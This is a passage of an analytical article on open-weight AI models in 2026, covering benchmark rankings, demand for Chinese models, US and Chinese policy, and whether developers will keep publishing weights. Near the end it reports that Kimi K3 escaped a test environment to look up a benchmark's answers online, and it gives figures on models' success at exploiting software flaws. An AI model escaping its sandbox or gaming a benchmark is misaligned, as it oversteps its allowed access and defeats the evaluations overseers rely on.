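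By the autumn, Trinity-Large-Thinking was far behind the leaders. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* gives it 10.8 on the last version of the Intelligence Index before the October change. The score dates from 17 October, six and a half months after Trinity's release. The table compares Trinity with other open-weight models on that version, using Willison's figure for K3.1 Pro.

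| Model | Country | Released | Index score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | October 2026 | 55 |
| GLM-5 | China | February 2026 | 21.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | April 2026 | 13.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | United States | March 2026 | 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS (larger model) | United States | August 2025 | 11.6 |
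| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 11.4 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | United States | April 2026 | 10.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | April 2025 | 9.3 |

These tests were much harder than April's, and Raschka (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions. Ranks can still be compared, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 Super, GPT-OSS and Trinity finished in the same order in October as in April. Because the two sets of tests were largely different, the choice of benchmarks does not explain Trinity's poor position in April.

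DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.6 points higher than Trinity overall, a difference too small to matter, and Trinity was ahead in science and coding. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 more than fourteen months earlier, well before Arcee decided to build a model of comparable ability.

In coding, the area where Atkins had promised least, Trinity scored 20.6, ahead of Nemotron 3 Super (18.1) and GPT-OSS (17.0). On agent tasks, for which Arcee had designed it, Trinity scored 0.2 out of 100, and the other two were only slightly better, at 0.6 and 1.8. Trinity's agent score in April had been the best independent evidence for Arcee's strategy, but the model could not handle the longer, more realistic office tasks that Artificial Analysis used by the autumn.

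Trinity had become much faster, however. Artificial Analysis recorded 347 tokens a second, compared with the 131 Design for Online recorded in May. A company with simple, high-volume work could still find the speed useful.

### Demand for the Chinese models

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after Kimi K3's debut because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026).

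American businesses were slower to switch. Fortune reported that in July only about 6% of businesses paying for AI used paid services that offer open-source and Chinese models, which suggests that most still preferred labs with closed models. On Hugging Face, however, GLM-5.3 had far more downloads than Trinity within days of its release in September.

These figures show that the newest Chinese models still attracted users easily, even after better American models began arriving in June. The figures do not measure market share, so they cannot show whether China's lead in adoption grew after March.

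### What the two governments did

The American government has encouraged open models since 2025 but has spent little on them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also ordered CAISI's tests of Chinese models, described open weights as strategically valuable and called for American leadership in them. It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities, and left each developer to decide whether to release its weights. The most direct support since then has been the National Science Foundation's $75 million for Ai2 and the Department of Energy's partnership with Arcee, which came with no announced payment. NVIDIA alone had invested more than ten times the foundation's grant in Reflection.

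Washington has put more effort into restricting China's access to chips. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned NVIDIA chips. In November, TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under American pressure.

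Such restrictions make it harder to train the next Chinese model, but they may also give Chinese companies a reason to keep publishing weights. Krywko argues that publishing lets Moonshot spread K3 far beyond its own computers. This helps a company more when it cannot buy enough chips to serve its customers. American hosts can run the model on chips that Moonshot is not allowed to buy, and Moonshot still builds its reputation.

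On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

The exemption protects people who use models such as GLM-5 or Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights are already public. It helps less with future models, which are not public until their developers release them. If the rules treat that release as an export, the developer would need a licence, and even a simplified procedure would give officials a chance to refuse or delay. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft. An American company that plans to rely on Chinese models for years now has to consider the policies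 of both governments.

### Will Chinese companies keep publishing?

Those who expect Chinese companies to keep releasing open models can point to what happened after April, when VentureBeat wrote that these companies were retreating to closed models. Seven months later, the best open-weight model in the world was Chinese, and its developer had published it within two weeks of launch. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. That warning assumes Chinese companies will keep publishing their models.

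Nathan Lambert is more doubtful about open models in general, mainly because of money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that their long-term future depends more on economics than on technical ability, since investment follows revenue. Lambert also expects closed laboratories to gain an advantage by training directly on their users' feedback, which is harder for companies that publish weights because much of the use happens on other people's machines. But Lambert expects open models to win a growing share of repetitive business work, which would attract investment in small, specialised models. Arcee, which Lambert advises, is in that market.

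Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures by July, thinks a world dominated by open weights would be undesirable. He called it "full AI communism" in a post on X that Krywko quotes. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has a direct interest in that argument.

Safety may be a stronger reason to hold models back. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Constantin reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the published version solved 81%.

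Moonshot has already built a model that was better at attacking software than the one it was willing to publish. The precaution was modest, since Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks and K3.1 Pro is still far more capable. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so anyone who wanted a free model to attack software could choose that one. If hacking ability keeps rising at this rate, Chinese developers or their government may decide that some models are too dangerous to publish, and American developers of open weights would face the same decision.
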